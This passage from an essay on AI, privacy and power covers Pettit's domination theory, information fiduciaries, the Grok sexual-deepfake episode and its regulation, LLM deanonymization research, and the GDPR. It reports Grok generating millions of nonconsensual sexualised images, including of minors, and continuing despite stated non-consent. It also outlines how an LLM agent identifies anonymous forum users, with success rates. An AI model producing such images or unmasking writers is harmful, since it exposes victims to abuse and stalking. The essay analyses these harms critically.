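On Pettit's definition, the company dominates her if it has the capacity to interfere with her at will and with impunity. Storing her records is not itself interference, but it gives the company a capacity to interfere if it could, for example, use them to raise her prices when she is desperate or steer her towards a lender that pays it commission. The company can do this at will if it can rewrite its terms of service, and with impunity if no court or regulator would punish it. If all of this is true,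 it dominates her even if its managers are decent and it has behaved well so far. If it has encrypted the records so that only she can read them, it has lost most of the capacity, even though it still holds her data.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) treats this kind of memory as a source of power distinct from surveillance or a loss of privacy. An AI system's memory lasts longer than a person's and is more accurate, easier to search and better connected. The paper lists "narrative control" and the accumulation of a user's vulnerabilities among the ways these advantages become power. For instance, if the woman and the company later disagree about what she asked for, only the company has the transcript. The paper offers propositions for others to test, so it does not show how often any of this happens.

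Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. If a company is very unlikely to misuse the records it holds, they see little to worry about. Pettit answers that a slave with a reliably kind master also runs a low risk of interference but is still under the master's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the aim as making him less of a master, rather than a better person. For most companies this dispute has few practical consequences, because companies change owners. Twitter's new owner in 2022 gained all the powers of the old management and had different plans for using them. Even someone concerned only with the risk of interference would therefore want legal limits when estimating that risk over ten years.

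Republicans also disagree about what makes power uncontrolled. Some consider power controlled if effective, widely known rules restrain its holder. Others think the people affected must control it. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A strict data protection law might satisfy the first group, but the second would want the assistant's users to have some say in the rules, which is closer to Kasy's citizens' council.

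### Where the masters come from

Pettit's theory can explain what is wrong with being at a company's mercy, but not why so many people are in that position. Writers on political economy look for the explanation in markets and law. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that companies such as Google collected far more data about behaviour than they needed to improve their services, turned the surplus into predictions, and sold those to advertisers. Steering people is the surest way to predict what they will do, so the companies had a motive to do that as well. Véliz makes a similar case against the data trade. If Zuboff is right, the well-behaved assistant company is under constant commercial pressure to stop behaving well. But her explanation fits some holders of power better than others. A firm funded entirely by subscriptions would have less reason to steer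 its users but could hold the same records, and the welfare office sells no predictions.

In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), the legal scholar Julie Cohen adds that law helped build this economy by treating personal data as raw material for companies to take, and that powerful companies reshape legal institutions to suit themselves. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain companies through the courts, because pressure from those companies may have changed the courts too.

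In 2020 the computer scientist Pratyusha Ria Kalluri published an essay in *Nature* titled "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power", and the title became a slogan. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) turns it into advice for managers. It argues that "bias" has too many mathematical definitions to guide engineers and doesn't cover harms such as disinformation and exaggerated claims about products. It also encourages companies to discuss internally what they will refuse to do.

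*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, 2023) traced three decades of research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, into later patents, covering more than 40,000 documents. The number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. When an institution, country or subfield produced papers that led to patents, most of those papers typically fed into surveillance patents. These figures do not measure how much surveillance anyone carries out, because many papers never lead to a patent and a patented system may never be built. They do show who can use the research, even before any system has identified anyone.

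The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, and its link to Microsoft, are good for society. In its view, organisations mostly use AI on people who cannot opt out or seek a remedy when it makes mistakes. These people lack power even when the technology works, since a welfare claimant whom a model rejects correctly is as much at the welfare office's mercy as one whom it rejects wrongly. The institute's remedies include organising workers, breaking up big companies and banning the most harmful uses of AI. It also wants campaigners to use data privacy law against market power, which treats privacy as a tool for redistributing power.

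The report is less convincing when it treats AI as centralising by nature. A few companies do control much of the computing power and data, but the institute also says that this power is contingent and that people could build different technology. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI must centralise power. Lazar is more open to the possibility that AI could help the weaker party, for example through a chatbot that gives legal advice to someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

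### Can the account be specific enough?

Critics can say that because power is everywhere, the power-centred account implies that everything is harmful, including parents and traffic lights. If its defenders then exclude every case in which nobody gets hurt, the account seems to identify only harms that an ordinary theory of harm already covers.

Pettit's version answers much of this, because it objects only to uncontrolled power. A central bank has wide discretion over interest rates, but it does not dominate anyone as long as it answers for how it pursues publicly known goals. A power theorist can even welcome automation. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that software could reduce domination by applying rules without an official's moods and prejudices, if citizens can contest the results. Hamilton also accepts critics' objection that television shaped opinion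 too, and adds that republicans could criticise television as well.

Hamilton's examples show that the account still needs a way to distinguish minor harms from serious ones. They range from a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise, to the Myanmar military's use of Facebook to incite genocide. Hamilton admits that the stakes for the shopper are low. Calling both cases domination is of little use to a regulator without something like Lazar's concepts of degree and scope to rank them.

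Hamilton also moves too quickly past the evidence on social media. He accepts that recent research dispels some fears about its algorithms, but says their potential to influence users compromises liberty anyway. Yet researchers can test whether that potential exists. If large changes to a feed barely affect what people believe, that is evidence that the platform lacks the power to influence them, not just that it hasn't used it. An effect on one voter in 500, as in the election example, would be easy to miss in a small experiment, which limits how reassuring such a result could be.

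Another complaint is that the account names no victim whom a court could compensate. The assistant's user is such a victim and could sue, but her loss is hard to price because it consists in what the company *could* do to her. Human-rights courts face a similar difficulty when people challenge secret surveillance that may never have affected them. In the election, nobody can even identify the 10,000 voters who changed their minds, and those voters may be happy with their choice.

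Defenders of power theories can reply that the law does more than award compensation. A court can order a company to stop a practice, a regulator can inspect the company, and a legislature can ban the practice before anyone suffers. Vote-buying is widely considered harmful even though the losing side cannot calculate damages. This reply seems right, but it leaves people dependent on officials who may be slow, underfunded or friendly with the company, whereas the privacy-centred account at least gives individuals something to sue over.

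The hardest objection for power theorists is that they do not say who should hold the power instead. In *Taking Power Seriously*, Solow-Niederman (2024) raises a version of this objection to Cofone's plan to make companies liable for privacy harms. Privacy scholars readily agree that privacy is power, she argues, but changing who has power means making divisive political choices. Good procedures cannot settle whether children need privacy from their parents or parents need to watch over them. Reforms that both American parties support tend to be procedural and avoid such questions.

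Writers who do name a new holder of power differ widely. Hamilton wants supranational institutions like the European Union to hold it, because multinational companies can escape national ones. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to form organisations that bargain with AI companies over the use of their information. Individual sellers get almost nothing for information because it costs almost nothing to copy. These organisations would deliberately create new centres of market power, and the paper asks competition authorities to promise not to treat them as cartels. Members would then need protection from their own representatives, as trade union members sometimes do.

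Power can often be reduced without anyone else taking it over. Pettit proposes reducing domination by protecting the weak, regulating how the strong use their resources, and giving the weak resources of their own. If the assistant company deletes the woman's records, it has less power over her and nobody else gains that power. This does not work for the search engine, because somebody still has to rank the results.

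### Should a platform owe what a doctor owes?

The best-known attempt to regulate the powerful in this field borrows from the law of professions. A *fiduciary* looks after another person's affairs and owes that person loyalty and care. Doctors, lawyers and accountants, for example, may not use what clients tell them against those clients. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) proposed that some online companies should owe their users similar duties, whatever the terms of service say. He thought these duties would be compatible with American free-speech law, since a lawyer has no constitutional right to reveal a client's secrets. The duties might also persuade courts to require a warrant before police obtain sensitive data from such a company.

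Balkin's test was how much trust and dependence a service creates, not how large the company is. He allowed that the ban on self-dealing, where a fiduciary profits at the client's expense, might be different for Facebook than for a psychotherapist. Answering questions from US senators, Hartzog (2023) extended the idea to language models, arguing that the more exposed people are to them, the more loyalty, care and confidentiality the law should require from whoever deploys them. The assistant that knows about a user's drinking fits this reasoning better than Facebook, because people confide in it much as they would in a professional.

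In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen warn that the proposal does not address the main problem and invites complacency about the structural power of platforms. Their *Symposium* post gives the main reasons. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from advertising that users mostly do not want. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms, but Facebook does not need to follow people around the internet to connect them with their friends. Clients normally understand the basic terms of a fiduciary relationship, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it collects data to classify their interests and traits. Khan and Pozen trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model combined with its market dominance, and they fear that fiduciary duties would displace the reforms that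 could change either.

The argument about shareholders is weaker than it looks, because publicly traded asset managers already owe duties to both clients and shareholders, and their directors may not sacrifice clients' interests to benefit shareholders. The argument about the business model is stronger, because a real duty of loyalty would forbid much of what Facebook does to make money, and Balkin did not want to abolish targeted advertising. *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, an Open Markets Institute article, noted that Mark Zuckerberg had appeared to endorse the idea, which suggests he did not expect it to cost Facebook much.

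Much of the disagreement is about which change in power matters most. Balkin would strengthen a check on companies' power, while Khan and Pozen are more concerned that a few companies hold so much of it. On Pettit's theory, an enforceable duty benefits the assistant's user because the company could no longer use her confidences against her at will and with impunity. Breaking the company into five would not give her that protection, since one of the five would still have her records. It might give her another company to switch to, and it would leave each company with fewer people to influence. A legislature could do both, unless Khan and Pozen are right that the milder reform uses up the political will for the stronger one.

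In *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions*, Cohen finds both sides nostalgic. Doctors and priests dealt with people one at a time and could come to know them, whereas platforms act automatically on millions at once. Competition law can deal with a company's size, but Cohen thinks it can do little about harms that come from personalisation. Balkin's duties are also owed only to a service's own users, so they do not protect the 100 job seekers who refused to answer the survey, or voters who never use the platform but live under the government it helped to elect.

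Cohen thinks regulators will have to invent new tools. Her example comes from Malka Older's science-fiction novels, in which a global information service must let others continually reconstruct and audit what it has done. A log that made this possible would help the welfare tribunal and anyone investigating the election. It would also record what the platform showed each voter, and so reveal what millions of people had been reading.

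## Sexual deepfakes and the identification of anonymous writers

A boy who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate can hurt her badly without giving himself, a company or a government any lasting control over her. Someone who uses AI to identify the writer of an anonymous post may gain nothing except that knowledge. The power-centred account is mostly about employers, platforms and states, so it is unclear how it applies to either case. The privacy-centred account easily explains the harm of identifying the writer, but it too has trouble with the fake picture, because the picture reveals no true fact.

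*Expanding the paradigm* (Zeide, 2025) describes middle-school pupils across the United States turning images of classmates into "deepfake porn". The best-documented case of sexual deepfakes, however, happened publicly on a social network.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk owns along with the social network X. Grok has an account on X and replies publicly to anyone who tags it in a thread. In spring 2025, xAI let users ask this account to edit photographs, and in July it improved the tool so that edited pictures kept a person's real face. Just before Christmas, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and children, and Grok was posting the results.

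*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the two main estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65% as sexualised, which scales up to three million images of women, men and children.

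The Center's higher figure includes anyone shown in underwear or swimwear, so it is not a count of victims. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the images will show the users themselves or people who don't exist. The Guardian reported that a researcher in Dublin read about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. That suggests the number of nonconsensual images is very large, but 500 posts are not enough to establish it.

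The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the estimate is not a minimum. Some of the swimwear pictures may also fall outside the legal definition.

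X and xAI say they started a crisis procedure on 28 December. It took them more than ten days to introduce technical limits, first for Grok's public account and then for the rest of Grok. Despite these limits, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

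### What regulators did

In June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because they had no valid consent from the people shown in sexual deepfakes made with Grok and because no reasonable person would think the practice appropriate. The companies answered that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The regulator replied that the companies had built the tool, ran it and offered it commercially. It told them to suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined but agreed to outside audits and other measures, and the regulator recorded the complaint as unresolved. It could do little more, and has since asked for laws that would let it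 fine companies and give them orders.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has the powers that Canada's lacks, but it has not reached a decision. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and could end in a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom narrowed the case, which covers only X, to illegal content. Early in 2026 it could not investigate the separate Grok app for making illegal images because, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, the Online Safety Act did not cover what a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange. The ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, could investigate the companies behind both X and Grok, and began doing so in February.

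The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

The US states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. They claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. SpaceX blames people who broke its terms of service and worked to get around its protections, and says they should be prosecuted.

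### The Take It Down Act

American victims have also had a more direct remedy since May 2026. The Take It Down Act, a federal law that Donald Trump signed a year earlier, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to let people report such images. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

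The law would have helped only some of Grok's victims. It covers nudity and explicit sexual content, so it generally does not cover a picture altered to show a woman in a bikini. The victim has to find the image and report it, and by then hundreds of people may have seen it. The law also does not stop anyone from making a picture and keeping it.

Someone worried about power will object instead that the Act gives anyone who files a complaint some power over what others can publish. A platform facing a 48-hour deadline will often find it safer to delete than to investigate. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the criminal offence but warned that people could misuse the removal process. Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was. The risk of misuse is a reason to penalise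 false complaints, which the Act does not do, but I would not call it a reason to leave victims without a remedy.

### The classmate and the company

In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old boy takes a photo from a classmate's public page, uses an AI tool to undress her in it and sends the result to six friends. The school finds out and suspends him. This case involves no concentration of power. If anything, power has spread out, because making a convincing fake used to take some skill with editing software and now takes a one-sentence prompt.

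Pettit's theory of domination does better, because it allows that one person can dominate another without an institution behind him. If every boy in the school can make a sexual deepfake of any girl whenever he likes and go unpunished, then all the girls are at the boys' mercy, including those the boys leave alone. All the girls share that complaint, but the girl whose picture went round has a further one, which remains even if the school reliably punishes the boys who do this.

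Power theorists can say more by drawing on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. In *Feminism Unmodified* (1987) and *Only Words* (1993), she argued that men's power over women takes a sexual form, and that pornography helps to maintain this inequality by making it exciting. She regarded pornography as something people do to women, rather than an opinion about them. On this view, the boy is drawing on a power that men already have, and the picture presents the girl, to herself and everyone else, as existing for men's sexual use. MacKinnon would resist calling this a privacy problem, because she thought the legal right to privacy had long protected men who abused women at home.

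The Grok affair fits her argument well. AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of the images it sampled showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some users posted their requests under women's selfies, where the women would see them, which looks more like punishing women for showing their faces than like private fantasy.

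It is less clear that MacKinnon's argument explains the injury to each woman. If Grok had posted three million pictures of invented women in the same poses, those pictures might have done almost as much to keep women subordinate, but nobody would have written, as one woman did on 5 January, "Immediately delete this". MacKinnon, however, never thought the harm was only collective. The ordinance she drafted with Andrea Dworkin in 1983 would have let individual women sue, for example if someone had coerced them into performing. A deepfake likewise uses a particular woman sexually without her consent. A federal appeals court struck down Indianapolis's version of the ordinance in 1985 on free-speech grounds, while accepting that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it.

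That seems right, but the explanation now rests mainly on lack of consent. Making such pictures without consent would also wrong a man, or a woman in a society where the sexes were equal. MacKinnon explains why the victims are mostly women and why the pictures do them extra damage, but the basic wrong does not depend on inequality.

Power theorists can also point out that xAI chose to release the tool. The Canadian regulator thought safeguards built in from the start could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost. xAI's privacy assessment had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk, and Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. One company's decisions exposed millions of people to this treatment, which is concentrated power in Lazar's sense. Regulating that company also makes sense because suspending boys one at a time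 will not prevent much.

But this argument is about who is to blame. The classmate would have suffered the same harm if the boy had used free software on his own laptop. Before Grok, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* found that the problem on X extended well beyond Grok. One post on the platform asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

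### What a fake picture takes from someone

The privacy-centred account at least starts with the right person, but the boy and his friends have learned nothing about her body. The Canadian regulator dealt with this problem by holding that a picture which appears to be about a specific individual is that individual's personal information, even if it is false. This brings deepfakes within the law but does not explain why they are wrong. When the regulator tries to explain that, it describes them as "disclosing physical and behavioural characteristics that are deeply personal", although the software made those characteristics up.

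Solove's concept of distortion, in which the harm lies in the falsehood, accounts for sexual deepfakes only when viewers believe the picture. On X, the request to make the image often appeared in the same thread, so viewers could tell it was fake, but the women were no less upset.

Contextual integrity points to the original photograph instead. One of the Tennessee teenagers now suing xAI had her yearbook and homecoming pictures used by her abusers, and *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports claims over photos of plaintiffs as children. Nobody who poses for a yearbook agrees to have the picture sexualised. But an image model may be able to reproduce a famous actress's face from her name alone. In that case no photograph moves from one setting to another, yet her complaint is much the same.

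Appropriation, another item on Solove's list, fits better. It means using someone's identity for another person's purposes, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret or tell a lie. Danielle Citron's *Sexual Privacy* (2019) explains that the sexual case is so serious because people need to decide for themselves how others see them sexually, and a deepfake takes over that part of their identity even though the body belongs to someone else or to no one. Appropriation also covers the picture that the boy makes and never shows to anyone, which distortion does not. British law now takes a similar approach. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) notes that creating such an image, or asking someone to create it, became unlawful there on 6 February.

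If privacy includes appropriation, a person can lose privacy even when nobody has learned, inferred or revealed anything about her. Angel and Calo could fairly object that this stretches the word again. The broader meaning seems worth accepting here, because a narrower one would leave out a wrong that almost everyone recognises. But the usual privacy remedies of collecting less data and keeping it secure will do little for the victims.

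### Names from ordinary posts

Identifying an anonymous writer is a more familiar kind of privacy harm, because the information revealed is usually true. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer traits such as location, age and income from seemingly unrevealing posts by 520 Reddit users. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, inferred about 85% of these traits correctly on its first guess. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, retells one example, in which a commuter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn" and GPT-4 linked the manoeuvre to Melbourne.

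Millions of people live in Melbourne, so that guess did not identify the commuter. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to find people's names. To check their results without unmasking people who wanted to stay hidden, they mostly used people who had already identified themselves. In one test, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

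In larger tests, the researchers used the software to find profiles in two sets that belonged to the same person. Its models picked out telling details, searched for similar profiles, compared the most likely ones and estimated how likely each match was to be right. *Recall* is the share of people the software correctly matched, and *precision* is the share of its matches that were right.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
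|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, agent searching the web | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, agent searching the web | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews | 27% | 82% |
| Hacker News users matched to LinkedIn profiles | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit users matched across film communities | 2.8% | 99% |

At the same precision, an older method that did not use language models had a recall of 0.1% on the LinkedIn test and zero on the film test. The results for the scientists are less certain than the others, because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the agent had found the right person.

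Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages may never have cared much about anonymity, and that a careful whistleblower would be harder to identify, so these figures do not mean that anyone can unmask two-thirds of anonymous writers. The film test is closer to what a cautious person might face, though 2.8% of 10,000 accounts is still 280 people.

Precision may also be lower in ordinary use than in the matching tests, most of which assumed that every writer was somewhere in the set being searched. A man looking for his ex-wife's account can't rely on that assumption. If he checks 1,000 accounts against a list of local people, and only 100 of the writers are on it, a recall of 45% gives him 45 correct names. If the software also wrongly names just 1% of the other 900 writers, he gets nine false names, and precision drops to about 83%.

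Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. The models make this work cheaper. Hardly anyone would have paid an investigator to spend hours on a stranger's forum posts, and that protected people who had never thought about their security. The lower cost helps stalkers as well as governments looking for their critics.

Power theorists can say more about a stalker who identifies an anonymous writer than about a boy with a sexual deepfake. If a woman has written under a false name about leaving a violent husband, and he works out that she wrote it, he may learn where she plans to go. He then dominates her, because he can interfere with her life in ways he could not before, and she may not know that he can.

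If a bored stranger identifies the anonymous writer, reads five years of her posts and forgets about her, the power-centred account captures about as little of the harm as it did in the case of the clerk who looked up a former partner. But the stranger has still linked her name to posts she wrote expecting that nobody could connect them to her. Solove's categories of identification and aggregation describe this exactly. Ogbogu similarly uses contextual integrity to argue that people who share experiences on Reddit do not expect to disclose sensitive traits to anyone able to analyse their posts.

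Remedies are scarce. A platform can remove a deepfake, but nobody can make the husband forget who wrote a post. AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify anonymous writers. In the test on scientists, the agent declined to name 22 of the 33, in some cases because it had no answer. Writers could post less, but Lermen and colleagues point out that these posts make online communities valuable. None of these measures helps the nine people whom the software named by mistake. One of them may have an angry husband come to their home over a post someone else wrote.

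## European data protection law

The Canadian regulator could act on sexual deepfakes because it treated fake images of people as their personal information. European data protection law covers information about people just as broadly, but it grew out of worries about what governments could do with computers.

### The census judgment

In 1983 West Germany planned a census of every household, and local authorities were to use the answers to correct their registers of residents. After widespread protests, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December that parts of the census law were unconstitutional. The court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide, in principle, when and how far others may learn about their lives.

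That sounds like Westin's definition of privacy, but the court also gave a political reason for the right. People who suspect that officials record who attends a meeting may stay at home, which harms democracy. The judges objected to officials using answers collected for statistics to administer the households that had given them, not to the census itself. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* (Yang and Yan, 2026) recounts that the court demanded limits on the purposes data could be used for, less data, deletion or anonymisation, and independent regulators. A revised law passed in 1985 and the census went ahead in 1987.

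The judgment therefore protected people from exposure partly to restrain the state. The German state of Hesse had gone further in 1970, when it passed the world's first data protection law. The law required the state's data protection commissioner to monitor whether computers were shifting power between the branches of government, which could happen without exposing anyone's secrets.

Yang and Yan conclude that data protection resembles the regulation of roads more than it resembles privacy. Traffic law lets people drive, but it requires licences and vehicle inspections and closes some streets. Data protection law similarly permits most uses of personal data on conditions. The comparison is weaker on scope, because data protection law covers only information about identifiable people, while traffic law covers every vehicle. This restriction is a large obstacle to using the law against collective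 harms, as Yang and Yan want.

### How the GDPR applies to hiring software

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Suppose an employer in the EU predicts which job applicants will soon be carers.

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes an applicant's address, even though it is public. It also includes the prediction about her, even if it is wrong, because the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has held that opinions about a person can be personal data. The GDPR therefore protects the seven movers whom the model wrongly marked as future carers. If the software predicted pregnancy, stricter rules for sensitive data would probably apply too, since the court held in 2022 that those rules cover sensitive facts someone could deduce from ordinary ones.

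The employer also needs one of six lawful grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or *legitimate interests*. Consent is unlikely to work, because people who need a job are not free to refuse. To rely on legitimate interests, the employer must have a lawful aim and show that it needs the data for that aim and that the applicants' interests do not outweigh its own. Screening out carers would probably fail the last test.

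*Purpose limitation* generally bars anyone who holds data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The research firm collected its 900 answers in confidence for a survey, so it could not simply reuse them to build hiring software. The German court had applied the same principle to the census. The principle restrains a company less than it did the German state, because a company chooses its own purposes. If the firm had announced at the start that it was building hiring software, people would have known the purpose, though the firm would still have needed a lawful ground.

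The GDPR's other main rules divide fairly clearly between the two accounts.

| Rule | What the employer must do | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation and storage limits | Collect no more than it needs and delete it when the need ends | Exposure |
| Security and breach notification | Protect the files and report most leaks to the regulator within 72 hours | Exposure |
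| Correction, erasure and objection | Fix errors, and in some cases delete data or stop using it | Both |
| Access | Give applicants their data and explain automated decisions about them | Unchecked power |
| Automated decisions | Let a person review certain decisions made by software | Unchecked power |
| Impact assessment | Examine serious risks before it starts | Both |
| Independent regulators | Answer their questions, obey their orders and pay their fines | Unchecked power |

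The right of access makes the organisation more visible, rather than making the individual less visible. An applicant who learns through an access request that the employer marked her as a future carer has evidence for a discrimination claim. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

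Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The GDPR's examples include rejecting a job applicant without any human involvement. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

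It was unclear how the law applied when one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

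In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that otherwise the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The same reasoning would apply to a company that sold carer predictions to employers who followed them almost automatically. In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scorer had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

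The SCHUFA ruling matters to a power-centred writer because it places duties on the company that influences thousands of lenders at once. In the bail example, those duties would fall on Northpointe rather than on each judge. But Article 22 only lets people challenge decisions one at a time, so even if every defendant won a review, Northpointe would still choose the definition of fairness. An organisation can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. Regulators say the employee's review must be meaningful, but an outsider can rarely tell whether it was. However, in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of some decisions to cut off drivers was little more than symbolic.

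### Assessments and fines

Before starting high-risk processing, an organisation must write an *impact assessment* describing what it plans to do, why it needs to, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the danger. It must consult the regulator if a high risk remains. However, the organisation rates the risk itself and need not publish the result. xAI's assessment that occasional sexualised deepfakes were a "low" risk shows how such self-assessment can go wrong.

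For the most serious breaches, regulators can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet. Clearview, an American company, replied that the GDPR did not apply to it. Fines do little to restrain a company with no European office or assets. Enforcement can also be weak inside Europe. In a 2020 survey by the EU's central data protection board, 21 of 30 national regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

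### What falls outside the law

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a city could keep the mayor's crowd counts indefinitely. The cameras might process personal data in the instant before they discard each picture, but the GDPR does not apply to the counts that remain. A separate EU directive governs police use of personal data, and it also applies only to data about identifiable people.

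Anonymous data can become personal data as technology changes, because the test is whether someone could be identified by means that people are reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. Lermen and colleagues showed that an AI agent could name some forum users for a few dollars each, which gave regulators a reason to treat more "anonymous" posts as personal data. Better identification software therefore makes exposure more likely but also widens the law's reach. It does not extend the law to true aggregates like the mayor's.

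Data protection law has more difficulty addressing effects on groups than effects on individuals. Each of the 100 job seekers who refused the survey could object to the employer's use of her own address, but none could stop the research firm from learning from 900 other people that recent movers tend to become carers. That pattern becomes information about a particular refuser only when somebody applies it to her. Charities can bring some claims on behalf of many people, but they too must usually identify a breach involving personal data.

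The GDPR also does not limit how much computing power or how many powerful models one company may control. A company that trained the world's most capable model entirely on licensed textbooks and computer-generated exercises could gain great power while giving a data protection regulator little to examine. If it instead trained the model unlawfully on personal data, a regulator might be able to order it to delete the model, a possibility the EU's data protection board accepted in a 2024 opinion. Deletion would severely restrain the company's power, but the order would depend on how the company obtained the data, not on what the model lets it do.

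### Did the GDPR help Google?

Some critics of the GDPR go further and say that it strengthens large companies. The best-known evidence comes from *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), a study of the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. These vendors often receive data about the sites' visitors.

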